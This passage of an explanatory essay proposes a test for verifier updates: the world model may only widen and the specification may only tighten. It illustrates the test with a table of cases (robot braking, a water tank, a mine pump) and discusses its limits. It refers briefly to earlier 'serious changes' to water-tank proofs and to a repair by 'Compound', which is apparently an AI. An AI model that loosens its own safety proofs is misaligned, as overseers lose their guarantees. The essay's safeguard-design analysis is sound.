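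W ⇒ W′ and S′ ⇒ S

If both hold, the update preserves all of the old verifier's guarantees. Wherever the old model is true, the new one is also true, so the system meets S′ and therefore S.

| Update | Does the new model allow all that the old one did? | Is the new specification at least as strict? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking figure lowered from 2 to 1 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| Robots must keep half a metre away | Yes | Yes |
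| Bus may lock, but not forever | Yes | Yes |
| Braking figure raised from 1 to 2 m/s² after the old floor returns | No | Yes |
| Full tank counts as safe | Yes | No |
| Three tank requirements become assumptions | No | Yes |
| Pump may run while methane and high water persist | Yes | No |

This test would have stopped both of the serious changes to the water-tank proofs. It doesn't require judging anyone's motives, and an AI can supply the proofs. It could also be combined with the other safeguards by letting updates that pass take effect at once and requiring a delay and an independent review for the rest. Compound could then have applied its repair immediately, if the repair had only tightened the rules.

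An update that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong. When the old floor returns, the robots should be allowed to speed up again, and someone has to supply measurements to justify the change. In the mine, no controller can satisfy both of the original rules once methane and high water occur together, so one of the rules has to be relaxed. If a verifier's owners accepted only stricter rules, it would allow fewer actions after each surprise.

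An update can also pass the comparison and still be wrong. A stricter rule can be dangerous if it prevents a necessary action, such as running the pump in a flooding mine. The comparison also has to include the definitions, because the line "both tanks are safe" can stay the same while the meaning of "safe" changes. And it covers only formal statements, so it can't detect when a measurement stops matching reality, as the robot's speed reading did when the mechanic fitted larger wheels.
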